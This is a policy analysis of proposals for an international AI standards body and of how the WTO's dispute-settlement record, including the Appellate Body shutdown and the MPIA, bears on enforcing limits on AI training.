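Trade penalties could also come too late to stop a developer that already had the chips it needed. An export ban would mainly make its next training run harder.

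### The 2023 blueprint

Trager's 2023 report had 12 authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify that a country had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. The 2023 version covered only civilian AI, excluding systems that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence agencies. This exclusion made agreement more likely, but it would let a government move a forbidden project into a military programme.

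Trager and colleagues sketched a licensing system that members could be required to adopt. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 FLOP. A licensed developer could start training after describing the planned run to its national regulator and having the risks evaluated, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban training at that level. Companies that trained large models would need a second licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct.

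Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need licences too. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models. These example figures leave a gap. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a data centre at the limit would reach the model threshold in about a month:

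10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

A data centre operator just below the limit could therefore host a training run that required a licence without needing a licence itself. Regulators could close this gap by lowering the limit for data centres, but they would then have many more of them to supervise.

Governments often hope that others will impose the sanctions needed to enforce an agreement. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. Enforcement would become the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it.

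This also makes the system more fragile. If a very large market left, the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it or abandon the condition. Trager and colleagues admit that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened the whole agreement. They also offer a milder version, in which members would only be asked to adopt the restrictions. It would be easier to start.

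Trager and colleagues argue that none of this requires a treaty, because countries would follow the standards to keep trading. Existing WTO rules would still apply, and these forbid arbitrary discrimination between countries but contain exceptions for safety and national security. They think the trade restrictions would probably qualify for these exceptions if the restrictions reduced the risks from AI and no less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

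The blueprint called for governments to agree on the body's structure within six months of a summit. More than three years later, Trager is still proposing that they create it, so the need for ratification cannot be the only obstacle. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could begin and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. That is realistic if those countries include the ones with frontier developers or the main suppliers of chips.

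### What the AI companies propose

The heads of several leading AI companies have proposed standards bodies for AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposes that the United States set up one funded mostly by companies. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American securities brokers under government oversight.

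At first, developers would voluntarily give the body their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test these models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of the year.

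The tests would control the release of models more than their training, though Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger became serious enough. The body would choose which models to cover using their scores on a changing set of benchmarks rather than a compute threshold. Benchmark scores track dangerous abilities more closely than compute does, but a developer cannot be sure of a model's scores before training it.

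In a *Financial Times* article on July 1, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for a US-led international forum. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts. It would set standards, analyse the abilities and risks of AI, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman's models for the forum are aviation standards and the IAEA, as *Global rules for artificial intelligence* explains. Countries and companies that broke the rules would presumably lose access to the best AI models.

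It is unclear whether China would be a member. In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported a US-led body that included China. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who after the G7 summit in June described a forum for "the different democratic countries" instead. A forum without China could still set standards for American companies, but it could not reassure them about their Chinese competitors.

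Press reports in September 2026 described a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to create their own standards authority. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to work with other frontier developers on a voluntary effort "with or without government support", but also asks Congress for mandatory national rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a related plan that month. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, it would begin with independent safety reviewers inside companies, continue with common industry standards in democratic countries, and eventually lead to global agreements.

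The companies disagree most about the role of government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's call for a federal agency, similar to the FAA, that could block model releases from its first day. Such an agency could also serve as the American regulator in Trager's system.

| Proposal | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | Member governments | The international body checks countries; national regulators check companies | National regulators; members can also restrict trade |
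| Hassabis | A US standards body, at first in consultation with developers | The same body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later the US government, by closing its market |
| Altman | A US-led forum of governments, experts and others | The forum, through certification | Those who control access to models and markets |
| Company authority | The companies | Outside reviewers, under Amodei's plan | Nobody with legal power unless governments step in |

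### Capture by industry

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Standards could also be too weak if large companies write ones they already meet. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act.

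Hassabis's plan includes some protection against both dangers. Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the testing body's board, and the body would eventually write secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. But it would still depend on money from the companies it tested, and would at first consult them about the tests. An independent board would also have trouble recognising a weak test if nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge worked for a developer.

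Trager's system is less exposed because governments would write and enforce the standards. Trager and colleagues also mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives its environmental, social and economic chambers equal votes. A similar structure would stop companies from outvoting everyone else, but it could make revising standards slower.

National regulators can be captured as well. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus. But the FAA, Boeing's national regulator, had left much of the certification work to the company. After the plane's second fatal crash, in March 2019, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded it before the FAA did.

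The grounding of the 737 Max is a good argument for having several regulators apply a shared standard, because one can act when another fails. The argument is weaker for limits on training AI models. The plane could not carry passengers in countries that had grounded it, but someone can still use a dangerous model to launch a cyberattack on a country that has refused to import it.

### Countries outside the club

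A standards body that begins with a few powerful countries would make rules for many others. TechCentral objects that Hassabis's plan gives no African government a voice in deciding which models reach its market. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* notes that the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 46 countries, already requires members to endorse principles that some had no part in writing.

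Trager and colleagues would give seats on the governing board to countries with and without frontier developers. They would also let the international body monitor companies for governments that asked, since many could not afford their own expert regulator. This would make membership cheaper and more useful. Smaller countries would still not have equal influence, because the leading AI powers would be unlikely to join if they did.

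Excluded countries could also form their own club. In mid-2026 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 38 members. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI, not to certify safety, so it is not a direct rival. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. A country that could get good models and chips from China would lose much less if an American-led body refused to certify it.

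Hassabis's tests would apply to frontier models from every country, but they would be particularly hard to enforce on Chinese developers. Some of those developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no authority can recall a published model. Regulating the websites and cloud companies that distribute such models would partly address this problem. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests that the United States could require these distributors to host only foreign open models that have passed safety tests. This would make unsafe models less convenient to use in America, but people could still download them elsewhere.

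Countries outside the leading group might also start a club themselves. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to join with EU members and make access to their combined markets depend on safety testing and independent audits. American and Chinese companies would have a strong commercial reason to comply. Such a club might therefore be a better first step than waiting for the United States and China, though it could not directly stop training in either country.

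### The company plan and the missing backstop

A purely voluntary authority would depend on companies following its standards even when they had the most to gain by breaking them. A developer that fell behind could leave, and the others would then have to decide whether to keep complying. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*, Wheeler points out that the FATF and Basel standards were not voluntary in practice, and calls for comparable enforcement of AI standards.

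The companies can reasonably answer that a voluntary effort would prepare for binding rules by developing tests and finding out which ones work, so that governments could adopt them more quickly. OpenAI itself does not want to rely on voluntary standards forever. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

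That answer works better for safety tests than for limits on training. Companies can share a test without giving up much competitive advantage, but each would want proof that the others had also slowed their training. The US government could enforce limits on American companies, as it showed when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. But President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of falling behind China, so no American regulator would currently enforce a company agreement to limit training.

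## How binding trade rulings work and how often they were obeyed

Critics of voluntary AI standards want more enforceable rules, and trade law has a long record of binding rulings between rival governments. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, count 623 disputes between pairs of WTO members from 1995 to mid-2020. The International Court of Justice had handled 178 disputes since 1947. The WTO's appeals tribunal stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so the years before then are the fairest test of the system.

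### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a government that thinks another member is breaking trade rules must first ask for consultations. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, the government can request a panel, normally three people appointed for that case. The panel decides whether the disputed law or policy breaks the rules. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case.

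The ruling next goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, where every WTO member has a seat. The body adopts the ruling unless all members object, including the winner, which almost never happens. Before 1995, adoption required consensus, so a losing government could block the ruling against it. Losing governments had often blocked rulings that the United States had won, and it pressed for strict deadlines. Other governments hoped that in return it would stop punishing trading partners on its own authority. In Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, by contrast, the United States or China could still block an inspection of its own facilities.

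A government that loses must bring its law or policy into line within a "reasonable period of time". The two sides agree on this period or an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as a guideline. If they disagree about whether the loser has complied, a compliance panel decides, and either side could appeal that decision too.

If the loser has still not complied, the two governments can negotiate compensation, which usually means better market access for some other product. If they do not agree within 20 days, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators set a limit that neither side can appeal. The winner carries out the retaliation itself, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

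Most of these stages took much longer than the rules intended, according to figures from Hoekman and colleagues:

| Stage | Deadline or guideline | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations, until members set up a panel | 2 months | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 2–3 months | 4.3 months |
| Period to comply | 15 months | 9.7 months if the parties agreed on it, 11.5 if an arbitrator set it |
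| Compliance panel | 3 months | 13.2 months |

An appeal against a compliance ruling added another 5.4 months on average. Few disputes went through every stage, but one that did so at the average pace, with an agreed period to comply, would have taken more than four and a half years before arbitration over retaliation even began:

5.4 + 17.1 + 4.3 + 9.7 + 13.2 + 5.4 = 55.1 months

### Why delay costs the loser so little

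A country that loses a WTO case has to end the breach but owes no damages for the harm it has already done. The winner must stop retaliating once the loser complies. If an illegal tariff cost a country $100 million a year and the case took the full 55 months, that country would lose about $460 million and have no right to recover any of it.

Reich (2017) argues in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* that the system rewards stalling, because a government keeps the benefits of its illegal policy for as long as the case lasts. Compliance panels issued 36 reports between 1995 and 2016 and found full compliance in only three. Given this record, Reich finds it hard to believe that every case involved a genuine legal question. Some governments were surely playing for time, but the numbers are weaker evidence of stalling than they look, because winning complainants tend to go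 back to a panel only when they expect to win again.

Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. Arbitrators usually estimate how much more the winning country would have exported without the breach, and let it restrict about that much of the losing country's trade each year. In some subsidy cases they have used the size of the subsidy instead. A penalty equal to the victim's loss may not deter a government that gains more than that from the breach.

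Retaliation also hurts the winner, since higher tariffs make imports more expensive for its own consumers and companies. The exporters harmed by the original breach get nothing. Spamann's *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice* rejects the common view that retaliation restores a balance between the two countries. Retaliation makes more sense as political pressure. Vidigal's *Remedies and Compliance* (2022) observes that governments target symbolic or politically powerful industries in the other country with tariffs high enough to shut out most of their goods.

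### Four disputes that reached the last stage

The dispute over American meat labels came closest to what the WTO's founders intended. From 2008 the United States required shops to label beef and pork with the animal's country of origin. Canada and Mexico complained that the rule made it more expensive for American meatpackers to handle Canadian and Mexican cattle and pigs. The United States lost before the panel and on appeal, replaced the rule with a stricter one, and lost twice more. On December 7, 2015, arbitrators limited retaliation to $781 million a year for Canada and $228 million for Mexico, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling*. Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork 11 days later, seven years after Canada's first complaint and before either country had retaliated.

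Even in this case the harm was difficult to measure. Bown and Brewster (2017), in *US–COOL Retaliation*, consider the combined figure of about $1 billion implausibly large. American imports of cattle and pigs from the two countries had never exceeded $2.5 billion a year before the rule, and reached $2.9 billion in 2014 while it was in force. The rule also coincided with a global recession, so it was hard to tell how much of the initial fall in trade it had caused.

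The European Union resisted much longer over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It lost on appeal in 1998, and in 1999 arbitrators authorised the United States to retaliate by $116.8 million a year and Canada by 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year. Both countries retaliated, but the EU kept the ban. In 2009 it agreed to admit more American beef from untreated cattle, and the United States began to reduce its tariffs. Taylor (2017), in *Beyond Retaliation*, counts this among the settlements that left the violation in place. The ban was popular in Europe, and the penalty was tiny compared with the EU's exports to the United States.

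In the cotton dispute, the United States effectively paid for more time. Brazil had shown that American subsidies to cotton growers broke WTO rules. In 2009 arbitrators authorised Brazil to retaliate by $147.3 million a year plus an amount that depended on how large some of the subsidies still were. Brazil never used this right. The United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while Congress put off reform, and it paid a final $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute.

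Antigua had the least success with its online gambling case. It depended so heavily on American imports that arbitrators gave it an alternative to tariffs in December 2007. It could suspend $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property, according to Crawford (2014) in *The Online Gambling Conflict*. In principle this suited a small country, because suspending copyright protection does not raise the price of imports as tariffs do. But Antigua had not used the right by 2022. Miles (2018) reported in *Antigua 'losing all hope' of U.S. payout in gambling dispute* that Antigua's ambassador said the country was "losing all hope" of a settlement, while the United States accused it of playing politics. The ambassador put Antigua's losses by then at $315 million, more than a quarter of its annual economic output. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported in January 2025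 that there was still no settlement.

### How often losers complied

Most disputes never got as far as these four. By the end of 2019, members had requested consultations 535 times, and panels had issued reports in 205 of those disputes. Governments settled or dropped most of the others.

*The Crisis in Geneva* (Kucik, 2020) found that complainants won at least one claim in 92 percent of panel rulings. When Hoekman and colleagues counted individual claims instead, complainants won roughly two-thirds. Litigation is expensive and governments mostly bring cases that they expect to win, so these rates do not mean that panels were biased. Kucik notes that over about a decade, governments around the world introduced more than 10,000 discriminatory trade policies, but members filed only 210 disputes.

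Estimates of how often losers complied vary much more:

| Study | Sample | What counts as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kucik | 123 rulings against governments, 1995–2011 | The government reformed its policy | 61% eventually, 44% on time |
| Reich | 141 disputes with at least one violation, 1995–2015 | No winner asked to retaliate | 81% |
| Vidigal | 205 disputes with a panel report, 1995–2019 | The dispute did not reach arbitration over retaliation | Over 90% |

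The two higher rates depend on Reich's and Vidigal's assumption that a dissatisfied winner would have taken the next step. This is often reasonable, but a government may also give up because the case is too expensive or the loser is too important an ally. Reich acknowledges this problem, and also points out that some losers complied after a request to retaliate. Counting them would raise the rate. Vidigal's rate is higher partly because many requests to retaliate never reach arbitration. The 205 disputes also include a few that the complainant lost, where there was nothing to comply with.

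Kucik's definition is the strictest, because a settlement that leaves the offending policy in place counts as a failure even if the country that won the case is satisfied. Some governments may also have reformed after the study's data ended. Kucik's rate is still the most useful of the three for AI, because the other countries in an AI agreement would want to know whether a government had changed its behaviour. By that measure, nearly four in ten rulings had not led to reform.

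Large economies had some of the worst records. The United States eventually complied with 59 percent of the rulings against it and the EU with 47 percent, compared with 78 percent for Canada. The American rate fell from 78 percent in the WTO's first five years to 47 percent between 2006 and 2011. Kucik links the decline to the Appellate Body's growing reliance on its own earlier decisions, which American officials saw as making new law, but the link is only a correlation. China does better on Reich's measure because no country had asked to retaliate against it by 2015, but it had also faced far fewer rulings than the United States.

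None of these figures measure deterrence. If governments dropped illegal policies because they expected to lose, the WTO was more effective than its compliance rate suggests. But Kucik also found that imports of the disputed products did not rise on average after a case ended, so winning a case may not have helped exporters much.

### How often winners retaliated

Reich counts 38 requests by winners to retaliate, in 27 disputes, between 1995 and 2015. Of these requests, 26 were against the United States. Vidigal lists 16 disputes in which the WTO had authorised retaliation by June 2022. Winners did not use the authorisation in more than 70 percent of these disputes, according to the chapter's text, but its table marks six of the 16 as used, so the true share is probably a little over 60 percent.

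Winners had several reasons not to retaliate. In three disputes, including the one over meat labels, the loser changed its policy before the winner acted. Brazil accepted money to settle its cotton dispute, and Antigua was too small for retaliation to have much effect. Brazil and Canada each won the right to retaliate against the other over aircraft subsidies, but neither did.

Retaliation also produced mixed results. Three of the six disputes in which winners retaliated ended in compliance. In one of them, the EU had permission to restrict about $4 billion of American trade a year over tax breaks for exporters. The hormones dispute ended in a settlement. The other two disputes were over large aircraft, and in these the United States retaliated against the EU, which later retaliated in turn. Vidigal concludes that authorising retaliation is of real but limited use. That seems fair, since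 only the most stubborn disputes reach this stage.

Small countries rarely obtained the right to retaliate. Apart from Antigua, Ecuador and Chile, every government that did belonged to the G20 group of large economies. Ecuador won the right to retaliation worth $201.6 million a year over the EU's banana rules but, as Taylor explains, was unable to use it. The United States was the only member that consistently retaliated when it could.

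### Would this work for a forbidden training run?

Complying late can repair much of the harm in a trade dispute. When Congress repealed the meat labels, Canadian and Mexican farmers could sell their animals on the old terms again, though nobody repaid their earlier losses. But a forbidden training run could be over before a panel met. Under rules like the WTO's, the offender would then owe nothing, however dangerous the finished model, because there would be no continuing breach to end. Deleting the model would undo some of the harm, but inspectors could not easily prove that nobody had kept a copy.

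An AI treaty would therefore need penalties for past breaches, which the WTO does not have. They would also have to be much larger than the harm that arbitrators could prove. Suppose a government valued a forbidden run at $50 billion and saw a 50 percent chance of being punished. A penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it on cost alone:

$50 billion ÷ 0.5 = $100 billion

The largest retaliation on Vidigal's list, against the EU over aircraft subsidies, was about $7.5 billion a year.

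Arbitrators would also find the harm from a training run even harder to measure than lost livestock sales. Economists can compare trade before and after a new rule, but nobody can reliably put a monetary value on a small chance of catastrophe. Arbitrators could avoid this problem by basing the penalty on the run's size in FLOP, much as they tied part of Brazil's retaliation to the size of American subsidies. That penalty would be clear and quick to calculate, provided inspectors knew the run's size.

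Trade harm can also be divided among countries. Arbitrators could work out separate losses for Canada and Mexico and let each retaliate for its own. If the danger from a training run is that a model escapes human control, every country bears the risk, and each has a reason to leave the burden of retaliating to others. If the main harm is that a rival gains a military or commercial lead, some countries lose more than others and would have a stronger motive to act. In both cases, governments could still adjust the size of the penalty by withholding chips or cloud computing in larger or smaller amounts.

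Some AI rules are much more like trade rules than a cap is. If a treaty required every member to license large training runs, a government with no licensing law would be in continuing breach, which its legislature could end by passing one. The WTO's record is reasonably encouraging for such rules, because most losing governments eventually reformed and few faced actual retaliation.

A ruling can also help a government do what it already wanted. Hoekman and colleagues give the example of a case that Mexico lost over the high charges of its dominant telephone company, Telmex. The ruling allowed the Mexican government to demand lower charges and blame the WTO. A government that wanted to restrain its AI developers could use an international ruling in the same way, though a government that believed it was in a race to develop AI would have no such use for one.

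Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the procedure faster by shortening every stage and copying a rule found in many regional trade agreements. Under that rule, a winner that thinks the other side has missed its deadline can retaliate straight away, and the loser then has to show that the retaliation is excessive. But even a fast procedure needs a penalty that the offender does not already face. In 2019 the WTO authorised China to retaliate against the United States by about $3.6 billion a year, and in 2022 it authorised retaliation of $645 million a year. Vidigal considers both awards of little practical value because the two countries were already raising tariffs on each other.

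## What happened to trade enforcement after 2019

The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States refused to approve new judges. The ordinary appointment procedure required every member's consent, so one member could halt appeals without anyone leaving the WTO or voting to abolish the court. A tribunal for AI disputes could fail in the same way if its founders copied that procedure.

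### How one country closed the court

The terms of the Appellate Body's seven judges began to run out in June 2017, according to *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry METI. The United States blocked their replacements, and by December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal. That judge's term ended a year later. The Trump and Biden administrations both kept blocking appointments, as pv magazine's *WTO finds US clean energy tax credits violate trade rules* (2026) notes.

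A government that lost a case could no longer veto the ruling, but it could still block the appointment of judges to hear its appeal, because every member had to agree to each new judge.

Colombia regularly proposes, on behalf of a group of members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States blocked this proposal for the 100th time on September 25, 2026, as McLoone (2026) reported in Law360. By November 24 it had blocked it 102 times, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The proposal then had 132 sponsors, nearly 80 percent of the WTO's 166 members.

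### What the United States objects to

METI lists five American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body. The body often took longer than the 90 days allowed for each appeal, and some judges went on hearing cases after their terms had expired. The body gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer. It also reviewed panels' findings about what a country's domestic law meant, though its job was to decide points of WTO law. Finally, it expected panels to follow its earlier rulings as precedent.

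The United States' broadest complaint is that the judges overreached by creating rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated. In October 2026 it told other members that it had found 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

The complaint about deadlines is accurate, since appeals took 4.3 months on average. The complaint about precedent is harder to judge. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) cites research by Kucik which found that earlier rulings make governments significantly more likely to settle later disputes early, because they have a better idea of who would win. But the WTO makes decisions by consensus, so a government that dislikes an interpretation is unlikely to get the other members to rewrite the rule.

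Colombia replies that WTO rules oblige members to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body as they arise, and that it should keep working while governments discuss reform. The United States says it cannot accept a fully working Appellate Body during those discussions. This position makes tactical sense, because the United States would lose its main leverage once the seats were filled.

Scholars disagree about the underlying cause. Comerma describes three explanations: overreach by the judges, failures in how the WTO governs itself, and the decay of the political bargain behind the trade system. The answer matters for an AI treaty because drafters could prevent overreach by giving a tribunal a narrower mandate, but careful drafting would achieve much less if a great power no longer wanted anyone to judge it. Some American statements fit the third explanation. *Breaking the impasse of appointing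 members of the WTO Appellate Body* quotes an American representative who asked in 2024 whether appeals were "a necessary feature" of the system. *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* (Kanth, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the United States defended its block on appointments as a way of preserving its sovereignty.

### Appeals into the void

Governments can still bring complaints, and panels still rule on them. But the WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and the winner cannot retaliate before adoption. A government that loses can therefore stall the case indefinitely by appealing to a court that has no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. As before, the loser owes nothing for the delay.

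Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, found that panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022 and that governments appealed 18 of them to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals. The United States filed eight of these appeals and India three. In 17 of the 18 cases, the government defending its policy appealed. A losing defendant can block the panel's ruling this way, but a losing complainant gains nothing from an appeal because no court will reverse the panel. The exception was China, which appealed after losing a complaint about American restrictions on solar imports.

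Pahis puts the overall appeal rate for 2020 to 2022 at 80 percent, in line with the years before the 2019 shutdown. But an appeal, which used to delay a ruling for a few months, can now stop it for good.

The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives a higher figure of 25 disputes with appeals pending on December 31, 2022. That figure presumably includes appeals that governments filed before the court closed. In September 2026 Jorge Castro, the director of the WTO's legal affairs division, also gave a total of 25 appeals into the void, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). His total probably leaves out the older appeals, because the WTO recorded four appeals into the void in the past year alone, and a count that included the older ones would have risen since 2022.

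### The clean-energy case

One of the four was a dispute between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI. The Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law, offered a bonus tax credit to clean-energy projects that used American-made components. China complained that this discriminated against Chinese products. It also challenged a tax credit for electric cars, but dropped that claim after the United States, apparently for domestic reasons, ended the credit in July 2025.

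| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| China files its complaint | March 2024 |
| WTO members set up a panel | September 23, 2024 |
| The panel issues its report | January 30, 2026 |
| The United States appeals | February 24, 2026 |
| Panel's deadline for ending the bonus credits | October 1, 2026 |

The panel agreed with China that the bonus treated Chinese goods less favourably than American ones, and it rejected an American argument that the credits were necessary to protect public morals. It recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by October 1, 2026, according to The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* (2026). China had waited 22 months for the ruling, which the United States neutralised 25 days later.

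The October deadline therefore passed without legal effect. The case will stay blocked unless the two countries settle it or agree to arbitration, according to ABC Color's *EEUU apela y deja en el limbo la disputa con China* (2026).

PV Tech's *US defends IRA domestic content bonus after China scores WTO win* reports that the US Trade Representative's office rejected the ruling, complaining that the panel had condemned the United States for defending its industries but had not mentioned the harm from China's industrial policies and excess capacity. The office may be right that WTO rules deal poorly with these problems. A government could have the same grievance about an AI treaty that limited large training runs, where it was ahead, but ignored what its rival did best. Before 2019, the United States would still have had to persuade appeal judges that the panel was wrong, but now it can block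 the ruling just by filing an appeal.

### A replacement by mutual promise

Other governments built a partial substitute. In April 2020, less than five months after the Appellate Body stopped working, 19 WTO members (counting the EU as one) announced the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. It rests on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which already allowed two governments to send a dispute to arbitration if both agreed. MPIA members promise in advance that, while the Appellate Body cannot work, they will use arbitration for appeals in disputes with each other and will not block rulings by appealing to it.

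Governments need to promise before a dispute arises that they won't block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. Pahis points out that a government doesn't know beforehand whether it will be the complainant or the defendant in its next dispute, so it has a reason to want a procedure that is fair to both. Once it has lost a case, it would rather block the ruling.

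Three arbitrators from a standing pool of 10 hear each appeal. They may consider only points of law that are necessary to resolve the dispute, and governments ask them to finish within 90 days. In the first case, Colombia had imposed extra duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, saying they were sold too cheaply. The panel found that Colombia had opened its investigation improperly, because it used prices in the United Kingdom as the benchmark without explaining why they were appropriate. Colombia appealed on October 6, 2022, and the arbitrators gave both sides their decision 74 days later.

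These rules address several American complaints, but the United States has not joined the MPIA. This suggests that slow appeals and unnecessary opinions were not the main American concern, though the MPIA has handled too few appeals to show whether its arbitrators would avoid overreach.

By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members, counting each EU country separately, and had decided two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Cambodia later became the 62nd member. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reported that the members then accounted for 60.4 percent of world trade. They include the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil. The United States and India are the largest traders outside it. Indonesia has not joined either, although WTO director-general Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala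 has urged it to, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

Two appeals in six years is a small caseload. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the better test is whether members keep their promise not to appeal "into the void", meaning to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, and some evidence suggests they do. In five of the disputes that Pahis studied, the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, either through the MPIA or in a separate deal. The losing defendant appealed in two and accepted the panel's ruling in the other three. His figures imply that the parties had no such agreement in the other 20 disputes, 18 of which were appealed into the void.

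Five disputes are a small sample. The governments that make these promises might also be more law-abiding in general, but the EU, China and Pakistan, all MPIA members, each appealed into the void against a government outside it. The EU did so again in November 2025, in a dispute over its duties on Indonesian stainless steel, and Indonesia appealed in the same case. The EU later defended its appeal by saying that Indonesia had turned down both the MPIA and a bilateral substitute, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The promise therefore seems to change what governments do, but they keep to it only with others who have made it too.

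Governments outside the MPIA sometimes make a similar promise for a single case. Turkey and the EU had two disputes at about the same time, one over Turkish rules on medicines and the other over EU restrictions on steel imports. Each was the defendant in one dispute, so each stood to lose if the other blocked a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body. They agreed that arbitrators would hear any appeal in either case. Turkey appealed the medicines ruling, and the arbitrators decided within 90 days. Neither side appealed the steel ruling. The agreement would have been much harder to reach if one side had been the defendant in both cases.

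### New complaints and settlements

Governments still file complaints at the WTO, but fewer than before. They filed an average of 24 a year in its first 25 years and only about seven a year from 2020 to 2022. Pahis thinks the risk of an appeal into the void is almost certainly one reason for the drop. The Jakarta Post reported 55 new cases by October 2026. If that count starts at the shutdown, as it appears to, the rate is about eight a year.

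The WTO's annual report recorded 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024 (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). This was the highest figure since 2019, but six of the complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026). The rise may therefore reflect an increase in suspected breaches more than renewed faith in the court.

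Complainants often know that a ruling may never take effect. Of the 22 disputes that governments started from 2020 to 2022, 14 involved at least one country outside the MPIA. A ruling can still help a government in negotiations. For example, since a panel issued its report in July 2026 on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars, China and Turkey have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone adopting the report while they talk, most recently until December 17.

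Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. In the two years before March 2026, the WTO adopted five panel reports that nobody had appealed, and governments resolved another eight disputes between themselves. This is fair evidence that the system is still useful in many ordinary disputes. But the figures don't show the terms of the settlements, and a defendant has less reason to offer much when it can always block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

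The defence is weakest when the complaint is against the United States. On November 24, 2026, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on many of its products. The United States objected, but under WTO rules that only delays the panel until Brazil asks again. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

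### Reform talks after Yaoundé

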